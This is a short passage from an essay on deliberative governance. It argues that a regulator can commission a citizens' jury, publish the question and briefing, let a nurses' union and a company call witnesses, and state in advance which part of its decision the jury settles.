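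A public body can set a narrow agenda too. Ohren and colleagues note that many citizens' assemblies are one-off experiments with unclear mandates and little effect on policy, and governments run most of them. But a regulator has no product to sell, so it can more easily ask whether anyone should release one. Before setting a limit on hospital attacks, it could commission a jury, publish the question and briefing for comment, let the nurses' union and the company each call witnesses, and say in advance which part of its decision the jury would settle.
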